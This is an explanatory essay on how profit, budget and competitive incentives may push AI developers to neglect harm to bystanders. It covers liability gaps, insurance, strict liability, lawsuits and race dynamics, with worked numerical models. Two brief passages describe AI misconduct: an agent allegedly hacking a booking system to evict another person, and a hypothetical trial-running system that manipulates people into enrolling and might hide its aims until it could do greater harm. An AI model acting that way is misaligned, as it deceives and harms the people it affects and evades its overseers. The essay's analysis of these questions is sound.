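# Do the incentives of governments and companies make powerful AI more likely to harm bystanders?

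## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Companies build and deploy powerful AI to earn revenue and a return for their investors, and governments may do so to cut their budgets or gain a military advantage. According to an argument now common in debates about AI policy, these goals make harm to users and bystanders more likely, because the people who decide how fast and how carefully to proceed do not bear all the harm that results. Economists have long reasoned in the same way about factory smoke and car accidents.

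In an invented example, a software firm has an AI bookkeeping assistant that, among other tasks, reports unpaid debts to credit agencies. Its engineers want three more months of testing, but a rival is close to launching, so the firm releases the assistant now and signs up thousands of small businesses. Weeks later, the assistant mistakes a woman for a debtor with the same name, and she loses her mortgage offer. She never bought the product or agreed to its terms, and she may never learn which program made the mistake. Nobody at the firm wished her any harm, but it gained customers by releasing early and she bore some of the consequences.

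### Collateral harm

Her loss is collateral harm, meaning harm to users or third parties that the deciding party did not seek but caused as a by-product of pursuing another goal. When an army bombs a command post, it intends the deaths inside, but deaths in the house next door are collateral if the army did not seek them, even if it expected them.

Whether a harm is collateral depends on whose decision is in question. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam emails intends the victims' losses, so the fraud is deliberate misuse. For a developer who left out a safeguard to save time, the same losses are collateral because the developer did not intend them. The argument about incentives concerns the developer's choice, not the fraudster's motives.

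Critch and Russell (2023) draw similar lines in *TASRA*, their classification of society-wide risks from AI. They ask in turn whether a unified group is accountable for the technology, whether that group expected a major effect on society, whether it expected a substantial risk, and whether it intended harm. They use "willful indifference" for cases where a group foresees harm and, without intending it, lets it happen as a side effect of pursuing a goal like profit or influence. Harm that criminals or states inflict on purpose falls into other categories. They illustrate willful indifference with a fictional company whose automated testing finds that the company gains users by making users cause problems for one another. Some employees object, but the moment never seems right to change a profitable strategy, and an outside audit finds nothing because nobody can interpret the system.

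The incentive argument applies most clearly to willful indifference. It also covers some harms that nobody foresaw, because a firm in a hurry puts less effort into looking for what might go wrong.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) classified a random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Hoffmann linked 89 of them to AI failures such as errors, malfunctions and bias, and traced most of the sample to unintentional mechanisms. One of these mechanisms involves no malfunction. For example, Starbucks introduced scheduling software that allocated shifts by predicted store traffic. Workers' shifts changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. The software prioritized cost savings, and Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company wanted to cause hardship.

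These counts need careful interpretation. Intent is a spectrum, as Hoffmann points out, and outsiders rarely see how a firm reached its decision, so the study treats cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. The database also relies on journalists, who favour striking stories. An unintentional failure need not come from a bad incentive, because careful organisations make mistakes too.

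### Externalities, principals and agents

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. The lost mortgage is one example. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several more that AI firms create, including environmental damage, loss of privacy, and the time and money users spend checking false outputs.

The cost of checking is a less clear case than the others. Buyers who know that a program makes mistakes will pay less for it, so the seller bears some of the cost as lost revenue. When buyers cannot judge the program beforehand, that part of the cost stays with them. The woman with the mortgage is in a weaker position than any buyer because she is not a customer who could refuse to buy the program.

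A second set of ideas concerns delegation, in which one party (the principal) has another (the agent) do a task, and the agent may have other aims. In *The Economics of Agency* (1984), the economist Kenneth Arrow divided the resulting problems into two kinds. In a hidden-action problem, the principal sees the outcome but not what the agent did, and chance also affects the outcome, so a bad result does not prove carelessness. An investor who cannot tell how thoroughly a safety team tested a product faces this problem. In a hidden-information problem, the principal may see the action but lacks the knowledge to tell whether it was the right one, as when a board approves a launch without hearing of a worrying internal result.

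Moral hazard means that people take more risk because someone else bears part of the loss or cannot see what they do. Arrow traces the term to fire insurance, which makes property owners less careful and can even give them a motive for arson.

Arrow also extended this vocabulary to strangers. In a car crash, he treated the driver who does the damage as the agent and the injured person as the principal. With pollution, the polluter is the agent and society the principal. He admitted that this sounds odd, and it fits AI only loosely. An important difference is that in the standard model the principal sets the agent's reward in advance, according to results, whereas the woman with the mortgage set no terms at all. If anyone sets them for her, it has to be legislators and courts.

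Decisions about AI usually pass through one of two chains of delegation. In a company, investors entrust their money to a board, the board appoints managers, and the managers direct staff. In a democracy, citizens elect a legislature, the legislature hands tasks to an agency, and the agency may hire a contractor. Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* uses agency theory to describe parliamentary government as a chain of this kind. A study of 17 West European countries with the same title divides the public chain into four steps: from voters to representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants.

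At each link, the party below tends to know more than the party above and may want something different. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to describe test results favorably, and so does an official who has promised savings.

More faithful agents would not solve the problem. If the bookkeeping firm's managers served its investors perfectly, they would still ignore the woman's mortgage, except to the extent that her loss cost the investors money. Tighter control could even leave her worse off, if the managers had been spending more on caution than the investors wanted. Fixing agency problems inside the chain does not remove an externality that falls on someone outside it. The public chain does give her a place at the top, but only as one voter among millions, and only if she is a citizen of the state that deploys the system.

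Legal scholars and AI researchers also apply this theory to AI systems themselves. Kolt (2026), for example, asks in *Governing AI Agents* whether an AI agent will reliably pursue the goals its user sets. That question is separate from the incentives of governments and companies, since a firm could own a perfectly obedient system and still release it too soon.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

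1. Those who decide how to build and deploy AI pursue their own goals.
2. Part of the harm that results falls on other people.
3. Those people cannot observe the risk well, make a contract about it, or sue effectively afterwards.
4. So more harm occurs than if the deciders bore all of it themselves.

Premise 1 requires only that decision-makers give other people's losses less weight than their own, which they can do without greed or malice. The premise can still be false. Arrow noted that ethics learned in training, formal punishment and reputation do much to keep professionals responsible when their fees give them no reason to be. An engineer who would be ashamed to hurt a stranger already takes part of the stranger's loss into account.

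Premise 2 looks strongest for small harms spread over many people, but some of the most vivid statements of the argument concern human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes an anonymous comment on companies that could earn trillions of dollars from AI able to automate the whole economy. The expert reasons that if such AI led to human extinction, the company would never face liability for the deaths, and summarizes the incentives as "privatized profits but socialized harms". The same expert adds that other developers' recklessness endangers every developer's employees. This complicates the premise, because the people making the decisions and their families would be among the victims. Still, a decision-maker who counts only those lives ignores nearly all of the loss.

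Premise 3 explains why the people affected do not fix the problem themselves. The woman could not bargain with the firm beforehand, and she cannot easily prove her case in court. If she had known of the risk and been able to bargain, she might have demanded compensation in advance. If she could easily prove her case, the firm would expect to pay and would take more care. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, developers keep private much of what they know about safety problems that arose during development and how their models did on internal tests. The report adds that harms can be difficult to trace to particular design choices, with responsibility spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, from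 the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that companies and government bodies that meet the formal regulatory requirements usually hear nothing more about the social consequences.

The conclusion also requires that more care would have reduced the harm, an assumption people seldom state. If no feasible test would have revealed the mix-up of names, the firm's incentives do not help explain it.

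Bengio and colleagues make the whole argument cautiously. In discussing market failures, one of four groups of obstacles they describe, they write that market dynamics "may create a mismatch between company incentives and socially optimal levels" of risk mitigation. They say private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. For example, an AI system might help someone make intimate images of a person without consent, causing the victim psychological and social harm. They call this a typical market failure because the cost of developing the product doesn't reflect all the harm it does to society. They describe this mechanism and cite research on it, but don't estimate how much harm it adds.

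### More likely than what?

"More likely" is a comparison, and the answer changes with the other half of it.

Economists usually compare a decision with the social optimum, which is the choice someone would make if they counted everyone's gains and losses. This is a stricter test than the numbered argument suggests, because a decision can benefit other people as well as harm them. In the bookkeeping example, with invented figures, releasing three months early brings the firm $4 million in profit and gives its customers a further $8 million in value above what they pay. It also creates an expected harm to strangers, which is the sum of each possible error's cost multiplied by its probability. The last column shows how large that harm can be before the decider would rather wait.

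| Decider | Gain it counts | Share of harm it counts | Releases early if expected harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that pays a tenth of the harm | $4 million | one tenth | $40 million |
| Firm that pays all of the harm | $4 million | all | $4 million |
| Firm that pays a third of the harm | $4 million | one third | $12 million |
| Society as a whole | $12 million | all | $12 million |

A firm that pays for a tenth of the harm it causes releases too early whenever the expected harm is between $12 million and $40 million. At $10 million it also releases early and strangers suffer, but the release is still worthwhile on balance. A firm that pays for all the harm holds back a useful product whenever the expected harm is between $4 million and $12 million. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, derive the general rule for a single developer. Private and social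 incentives agree only when the ratio of unpaid to paid harm equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. Here consumers gain twice what the firm gains, so the unpaid harm must be twice the paid harm, which means the firm pays for one third of the total.

The benefits that spill over to others may be very large. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture about 2.2 percent of the total gain from innovation. That figure is an average for non-farm business over the whole postwar period, so it is weak evidence about any particular AI product. It does show why a firm that does not pay for all the harm it causes is not necessarily releasing too much, since it may not capture all the benefit either. But adding up gains and losses does not show who receives them,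 and cheaper bookkeeping for thousands of businesses does not compensate the woman who lost her mortgage.

Comparing several developers with a single one isolates a different cause, competition. A firm without rivals would still neglect harm it does not pay for, so *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this neglect from the effect of competition. Competition can make firms more or less cautious. In the model of Choi and colleagues, rivals may release too early to win the extra market share that goes to the first firm to market, or may wait to learn from each other's mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competing firms that build products on another company's model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the company that supplies the model may invest too little.

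Replacing the firm with a state removes the shareholders but may not remove the risk to bystanders. Outside AI, David Konisky and Manny Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States that provide similar services under the same environmental laws. Publicly owned facilities broke the rules more often and were less likely to face fines or other sanctions, reports Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9 percent more likely to be out of compliance with the Clean Air Act, the two researchers wrote on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, and pollution rules differ from AI, but the finding does count against the idea that profit is the only motive that leaves bystanders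 exposed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) and finds that a cautious public developer entering the race can still improve welfare in some environments.

The remaining comparison is with no deployment at all, which suits practical questions about a particular tool. Chicago's police introduced ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, in 2016. Hoffmann cites an evaluation which found that over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier level, while officers reached emergency callers later and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator. In other settings the comparison may favour the machine, since human bookkeepers also mix up people with the same name. But it is a poor test of incentives, because even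 a developer who counted every stranger's loss in full would release some products that occasionally hurt people. Harm above the level of no deployment is therefore weak evidence that the decision-maker's motives were at fault.

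## When the maker does not pay for all the harm

In the bookkeeping example, the firm could estimate how much harm it would cause. Real developers often have only a rough idea whether a new system is dangerous at all, so they take a risk by releasing it. How much risk they will take depends partly on the liability gap, which is the difference between the harm a product does and what its maker has to pay for it. Choi and colleagues first analyze this for a firm without rivals, then add competition.

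### How much risk the firm accepts

In the model, a product is either safe or unsafe. A safe product earns the firm a profit of 1 and gives consumers a benefit of C beyond what they pay. The unit could be a million dollars or a billion. An unsafe product does harm worth D, of which the firm pays L. The probability that the product is unsafe is λ (lambda).

The firm releases if its expected profit, 1 − λ, is larger than its expected payment, λL, which happens when λ is below 1/(1 + L). Someone counting everybody's gains and losses would release if (1 − λ)(1 + C) is larger than λD, which happens when λ is below (1 + C)/(1 + C + D). L is not in this second formula because damages only move money from the firm to its victims.

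Suppose that C is 2, D is 30 and L is 4. The firm releases at any risk below 20 percent, although release is worthwhile for society only below 9.1 percent. At a risk of 15 percent, the firm expects 0.85 in profit and 0.60 in damages, so it releases. For society, the expected benefit is 2.55 and the expected harm is 4.50.

Other invented values give different verdicts:

| Consumers' benefit (C) | Harm if unsafe (D) | Firm pays (L) | Firm releases below a risk of | Release is worthwhile for society below |
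|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 4 | 20% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| 9 | 30 | 4 | 20% | 25% |

Raising the firm's payment from 4 to 10 makes the two limits equal, even though the firm still pays only a third of the harm. The limits are equal whenever L = D/(1 + C), which is the rule from the bookkeeping example written in symbols.

When consumers gain 9, release is worthwhile up to a risk of 25 percent, but the firm stops at 20 percent. It is too cautious even though other people bear 26 of the 30 units of harm. This weakens the incentive argument, because it shows that leaving harm to others does not by itself prove that a firm releases too much. Nobody has the figures for C, D and λ needed to settle whether firms at the frontier do.

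But this defence of the firm covers only the decision to release. Suppose the firm will release anyway and can spend money to make the product safer. With the same payoffs, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (1 + L) to the firm and 0.01 × (1 + C + D) to society. When C is 9 and L is 4, that is 0.05 to the firm and 0.40 to society. The firm that was too reluctant to release also spends too little on precautions, because safety would protect consumers' benefits as well as strangers, and the firm gains little from protecting either. Even when L is 10 and C is 2, so that the firm makes the right decision about release, it values extra safety at a third of its worth to society, so a single level of liability cannot correct both choices.

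### What testing adds

Choi and colleagues also add a second period to the model, so that the firm either releases the product now or spends the first period testing it. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it catches an unsafe one only some of the time. If the firm releases an unsafe product without testing it, the harm happens once, everyone learns that the product is unsafe, and the firm withdraws it.

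This example uses the original values (C = 2, D = 30, L = 4), a risk of 20 percent, a test that catches 80 percent of unsafe products, and equal weight on both periods. A clean test result would lower the risk to 4.8 percent. For society, immediate release has an expected value of −1.2, while testing first and releasing only after a clean result has an expected value of +1.2. The firm expects 0.80 from releasing now and 0.64 from testing first. It skips the test because waiting costs it a period of profit, while testing saves it only its own share of the harm avoided.

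The firm runs the test when the risk is between 23.8 and 55.6 percent, but testing is worthwhile for society in a lower range, from 11.1 to 33.3 percent. Above 33.3 percent, the product should not be released even after a clean test, yet the firm will release it if the test finds nothing. Raising L to 10 makes the firm's limits match society's. If the test improves but liability does not, the firm will still sometimes skip a test it should run, or release a product it should withhold because the test came back clean.

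If a test catches fewer than half of unsafe products, neither the firm nor a social planner would wait before releasing the product. Releasing it is a better way to learn whether it is safe, although this means experimenting on the public. That result depends on being able to withdraw the product before it does more damage. Choi and colleagues point out that the information gained from release has no value to the firm if it cannot withdraw the product. Withdrawal is plausible for a chatbot running on the company's own servers, but much less so for a model that anyone can download and keep.

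### Why the payment falls short

Outside the model, somebody has to make the firm pay. Suppose the victim loses $50,000 each time the bookkeeping assistant mixes up names, and one victim in ten discovers the cause, sues and wins. The firm then pays an average of $5,000 per victim, however much money it has.

Proof gets harder when several companies contributed to the product. Axios reports in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. That person might blame the user, the business that set up the agent, the cloud provider or the company that made the model.

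Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to see inside an opaque AI model to find fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. Fault is harder to infer from a refused mortgage, since banks turn people down for many reasons.

A victim who can show what happened may still lose. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI governance, explains why in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema. Weil considers negligence the only route to liability clearly available under current US law, and it requires the victim to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts interpret reasonable care narrowly. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether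 the trip was worth the danger to others.

Weil expects the same treatment for AI. If a developer does all the standard testing and someone then gets around the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, the developer is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. In the model, L can be zero for a firm that follows common practice, no matter how large D is.

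Some harms never reach a court. Weil doubts that anyone could sue over AI-driven election interference or misinformation. A developer might also publish technical details that help others catch up, and so provoke the leading companies into careless releases. If one of those releases hurt somebody, the victim could not plausibly sue the developer that published the details.

### When the firm cannot pay

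Economists call people or firms judgment-proof when they could not pay the damages a court would award. Steven Shavell did much to develop the theory. Someone with $1 million who might cause $10 million of harm can lose only that $1 million, so the other $9 million gives them no financial reason to be careful. In the single-firm model, a court could order a payment of 10, but a firm with assets of 4 would pay only 4 and would still accept a 20 percent risk.

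Trout (2025) reviews the research in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and finds strong evidence of this effect in environmental liability. However, precautions cost a nearly insolvent firm less than they appear to, because victims might otherwise have taken the money in court. Shavell notes that this matters less when harm is less likely, so it does little to restrain a firm that faces a small chance of a catastrophe.

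The AI policy writer Dean Ball applied the idea to AI developers in 2026, in a passage quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026). Ball imagines that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, releases a model and someone uses it for a cyberattack that causes $5 trillion of damage. He values the company at $800 billion, so it would be insolvent long before it had paid for the attack. Ball therefore sees little incentive for the company to prevent such an event if prevention costs real money today.

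Baker thinks "little incentive" is too vague and puts numbers on it. Much of a company's market value is goodwill, which disappears in a crisis, so he assumes that a firm worth $800 billion could lose at most $400 billion. If the $5 trillion event has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, eliminating that risk is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the firm. Society's stake is 12.5 times the firm's, but the gap in spending is smaller because the first precautions remove the most risk. In Baker's illustration, the firm would spend $13.3 million when $35.2 million would be justified. The $22 million it saves is small for a company of that size, but the public faces more than ten times as much expected harm as it would if the firm spent the justified amount.

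Trout finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof. This sounds like the opposite of Ball's conclusion, but the two mostly have different harms in mind. Trout asks whether a developer could survive a bill of $20 billion, a figure based on the most coverage a single company can buy from commercial insurers, not on an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay. Many startups plausibly could not. Trout was less sure about Anthropic and OpenAI, which might be able to raise the money if their investors remained confident.

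The figures for startups date from 2025, when Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. At Ball's figure of $800 billion, the company looks much more able to survive a $20 billion bill, although a high valuation is not the same as cash. Growth on that scale would still not cover a $5 trillion bill, and even Alphabet had a market value in the low trillions when Trout wrote.

So Ball's point holds for catastrophes costing trillions of dollars, and Trout's for large accidents that commercial insurance can still cover. Neither point is very relevant to everyday harms like the lost mortgage. Any large developer could pay for those many times over, but its payments stay low because it is hard to sue.

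Trout also doubts that solvency is the main influence on how these companies behave. The theory assumes that a firm cares only about its current assets, not about future profits or anything other than money. Trout suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. The race for market share and founders' overconfidence seem to Trout at least as important. This is a guess about two men's psychology, but it is a fair warning against expecting too much from making companies better able to pay for harm.

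### Insurance and its limits

Insurance can give a reason to take care even to a judgment-proof firm, one that could not pay for all the harm it might cause. An insurer that prices risk accurately charges the firm a yearly premium for an unlikely loss that the firm might never have to pay in full. If the insurer can see that the firm has become safer, the premium falls. But insurance also brings moral hazard, since insured firms may take less care. Insurers try to limit this through deductibles, inspections and refusing cover to firms that do not meet their standards. Critics reply that insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers, or encourage firms to complete checklists without becoming safer.

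A firm that could never pay for a catastrophe has no incentive to insure against one, so the usual remedy is to require insurance. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that such requirements can improve outcomes.

Existing insurance policies probably cover most of the small losses AI has caused so far, such as those from false outputs or copyright violations, although insurers have begun to write AI exclusions. But standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any single claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

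Trout proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through a specialized insurer that they own jointly. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to watch the others. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout expects insurers to do the most good with rare, large accidents that hurt people who are not customers, since market pressure does least to prevent those. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research, and the proposal leaves routine risks to the ordinary market.

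None of this would cover the $5 trillion attack, let alone human extinction. One proposal, on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025), would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible firm can pay. Compensation would then be limited by the industry's assets rather than one firm's, and companies would have a reason to object when a rival behaves recklessly. But careful firms would also have to pay for harm caused by careless ones. An earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), proposed that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a compulsory fee based on their risk, as estimated by surveys of experts, including people at the companies. Developers would pay the fee in advance, so it would give them a reason to reduce risk even if a catastrophe would leave no one to sue. However, the surveys would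 have to be roughly right about events that have never happened.

### Strict liability and punitive damages

Weil would rather change what the courts do. Under strict liability, people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the damage they cause even if they were careful, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil argues that building powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands belongs in the same category. Victims would then not have to prove that the developer broke an accepted standard, which may be inadequate while the safety problems remain unsolved. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, also calls for strict liability, but only for catastrophic harm from the most powerful models.

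Strict liability still fails when the damage exceeds what the firm can pay. Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, after near misses. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company compensates the injured, but the incident also shows that it deployed a system willing to deceive people. A more cunning system might have waited for a chance to do far more harm, and Weil would have the court charge the company for that larger risk too.

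Whether this works depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose the most that a court can collect is $20 billion and the feared catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, adding $5 billion to each award makes the firm face the full expected cost. If there are only ten, each award would have to include an extra $500 billion, which the court could not collect. Weil gives the same two ratios and accepts that at ten to one, punitive damages would probably fail to deter the most extreme risks. A system clever enough to hide its aims until it can do serious damage would produce few near misses. Firms would also have a strong motive to train away the small, embarrassing failures without reducing the large danger. Courts could weaken that motive by awarding punitive damages only where the obvious precaution against the small harm would also have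 cut the large risk.

Courts would have to estimate the size of a catastrophe that did not occur, and Weil admits that the methods for doing so need work. He also concedes that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that liability does little to restrain governments, which the law often protects from lawsuits.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, raises a different objection in the Yale Journal on Regulation. He argues that negligence liability fits general-purpose AI models better than strict liability does, partly because it is more sensitive to the benefits that risky activity brings to other people. The model's results support this concern. With C at 2 and D at 30, a firm facing full liability will not release if the risk is above 3.2 percent, even though release is worthwhile up to 9.1 percent.

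Weil answers that if the benefits outweigh the risks, customers will pay higher prices and releases will continue at about the same pace. This is correct when the firm can charge for the whole benefit. It would then earn 3 instead of 1, and would stop at 3/(3 + 30), or about 9.1 percent. Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 2 percent of the gains, which suggests that most firms capture far less than the whole benefit, at least over the long run.

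Weil's argument is stronger on precautions. A firm that pays 30 values a one-point cut in risk at 0.31, close to the social value of 0.33, while a firm that pays 10 values it at 0.11. Negligence law could in principle punish firms that skimp on safeguards without discouraging worthwhile releases. But courts would have to know which safeguards were reasonable, and would sometimes have to judge whether releasing the model was reasonable at all. Weil's account of the SUV suggests that courts seldom consider that second question.

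### Safety that benefits somebody else

Weil notes that developers may do too little safety research even if they expect liability to make them pay for all the harm they cause, because a company that pays for the research captures little of its value when everyone can use the results.

Tsoy finds a related problem in a model of the supply chain, where one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the language model safer, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms may then add safety training of their own. When the language model gives a customer bad legal advice, the firm that deployed it loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider gains from safety only indirectly, because firms will pay more for a safer model.

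In a hypothetical case, ten travel agencies each use the model as a chatbot. Further safety training would cost the provider $6 million and save each agency $1 million, or $10 million in total. If the provider can capture half of that saving through higher fees, it recovers only $5 million, so it does not do the training. The agencies would willingly pay the provider to do it, but they negotiate separately, and only after the provider has decided.

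Tsoy's formulas show that the shortfall can be larger than the provider's share suggests. A provider that charges a flat subscription and wins half the gain in bargaining collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the industry's profit. This assumes that the data's useful effect grows with the square root of the amount and that the agencies still do some safety work themselves. Charging per unit of text reduces the provider's investment further, because it discourages use of the model and so shrinks the gains to be shared.

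Tsoy concludes only that the provider may underinvest in safety. One round of safety training serves every customer, so a provider with many customers can find it worth investing so much that its customers stop doing safety work of their own. Competition among the customers also affects the total amount of safety work. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Its main version assumes that the provider is not liable for accidents, but Tsoy finds similar results when it is. A subsidy for the provider's safety work or a minimum safety standard would help more directly, although a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market.

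### Where American law stands

Strict liability for AI remains mostly a proposal in the United States. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms for reasonable practice are still developing. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies to test more, as it has in computer security. The European Union has gone further, with a directive due in December 2026 that makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

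Lawsuits involving AI are growing in number and variety, according to EconoFact (2026). Patients have sued health insurers, for example, claiming that AI systems improperly denied care their doctors recommended. Most AI lawsuits ask for money after an injury, but in the autumn of 2026, several plaintiffs asked courts to act before an injury occurred.

In September, Florida, which was already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, asked a judge to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, though the motion may not have caused the pause. In October,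 eight more states sued, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that it is aligned with human values.

The broadest request came on November 12, when Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Public Citizen, 2026, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*). They want the court to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models. Their claim rests on California's unfair competition law. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems, and they cite recent cyberattacks by AI systems and warnings from the companies' own leaders. To show that they were harmed themselves, the nonprofits say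 they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

A court order of this kind avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a firm's ability to pay for a catastrophe does not matter if the order prevents it. But in the single-firm model, a complete halt makes sense only if the risk of every new product is above the social limit. The judge would have to decide whether that is true for five companies at once, without reliable figures for the risk, the harm or the benefits. The plaintiffs would also have to persuade the court that they may sue over a disaster that has not happened. Lawyers who considered that question for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urged caution.

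## How competition changes the choice between speed and safety

A firm that stops to test a product loses a period's profit, and if it has a rival, it may also lose customers permanently. Choi and colleagues add a second, identical firm to their model to find out when the risk of losing customers leads both firms to release too early.

### Two firms and a head start

The products and tests work as before. A product is unsafe with probability λ, and if it is, its maker pays L. A firm with the whole market earns 1 in each period if its product is safe. If the two firms share the market equally, each earns or pays half as much.

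Competition introduces two new quantities. The first, k, is the share of the later market that a firm keeps if it alone released early and its product was safe. A k above one half is a first-mover advantage, meaning extra market share or profit from releasing before a rival. The second, ρ (rho), measures how closely the firms' risks are related. At 0 the risks are independent, and at 1 the products are either both safe or both unsafe. The firms also weight the later period by δ (delta), which is above 1 if that period lasts longer than the first.

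Suppose λ is 20 percent, L is 5, δ is 2 and ρ is 0.5, and that testing catches every unsafe product. The chance that both products are safe is then 72 percent, and each firm has an 8 percent chance of being the only one with a safe product.

If both firms wait, each earns nothing in the first period. In the later period, each has a 72 percent chance of holding half the market and an 8 percent chance of holding all of it, for an expected profit of 0.44, or 0.88 after multiplying by δ = 2. If both release early, their expected later profits are the same, because the unsafe products disappear either way. But in the first period each expects to earn 0.40 from its half of the market and pay 0.50 in damages, a loss of 0.10 that lowers its total to 0.78.

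Both firms would therefore rather wait together. Whether they do depends on what one of them could gain by moving alone:

| Share the first mover keeps (k) | Both wait | Both release early | Firm releases alone | Firm waits while its rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 55% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

When the first mover keeps 80 percent, a firm whose rival waits earns 1.11 by releasing and 0.88 by waiting. If the rival releases, the firm earns 0.78 by also releasing and 0.45 by waiting. Releasing earns more whatever the rival does, so the firms race to the bottom: both release, and each earns 0.78 instead of the 0.88 it would earn if both waited. When the first mover keeps 55 percent, waiting earns more whatever the rival does, so both firms wait.

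When k is 60 percent, each firm does best by copying the other, so both wait if they expect each other to wait, and both release if they expect each other to release. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out. In this example, it can happen when k is between about 57 and 64 percent. Within that range, a firm will wait if its rival makes a believable promise to wait. Above it, a firm releases even if it is certain its rival will wait.

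Setting liability at the right level for a single firm does not prevent a race between competing firms. Suppose that consumers gain 2 from a safe product and that an unsafe one does harm worth 15. The right payment under the single-firm rule is then 5, and a firm without rivals would test first. Two competing firms with k at 80 percent would release without testing, leaving society worse off by 0.6. A payment above about 8.3 would make both firms wait, but it would also sometimes make a firm without rivals test a product that society would want immediately.

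Choi and colleagues therefore suggest setting liability by the single-firm rule and dealing with competition separately, by reducing the first-mover advantage and making AI systems less alike. They accept that governments may have few ways to do either, and see this as a reason to regulate risky releases directly.

Similarity matters because a head start is worth most when the rival also turns out to have a safe product and stays in the market. Developers build many AI products on the same few underlying models, so the products' faults are probably related. In the example, the effect is modest. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the share above which both firms release regardless falls from about 66 to 62.5 percent.

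The size of the head start matters more, and Choi and colleagues do not estimate it for any real product. They give three reasons to expect a large one. Early users supply data that improve the product, a company with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and customers find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. But Choi and colleagues also cite work by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright suggesting that the data advantage is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when extra data soon stop helping.

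### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

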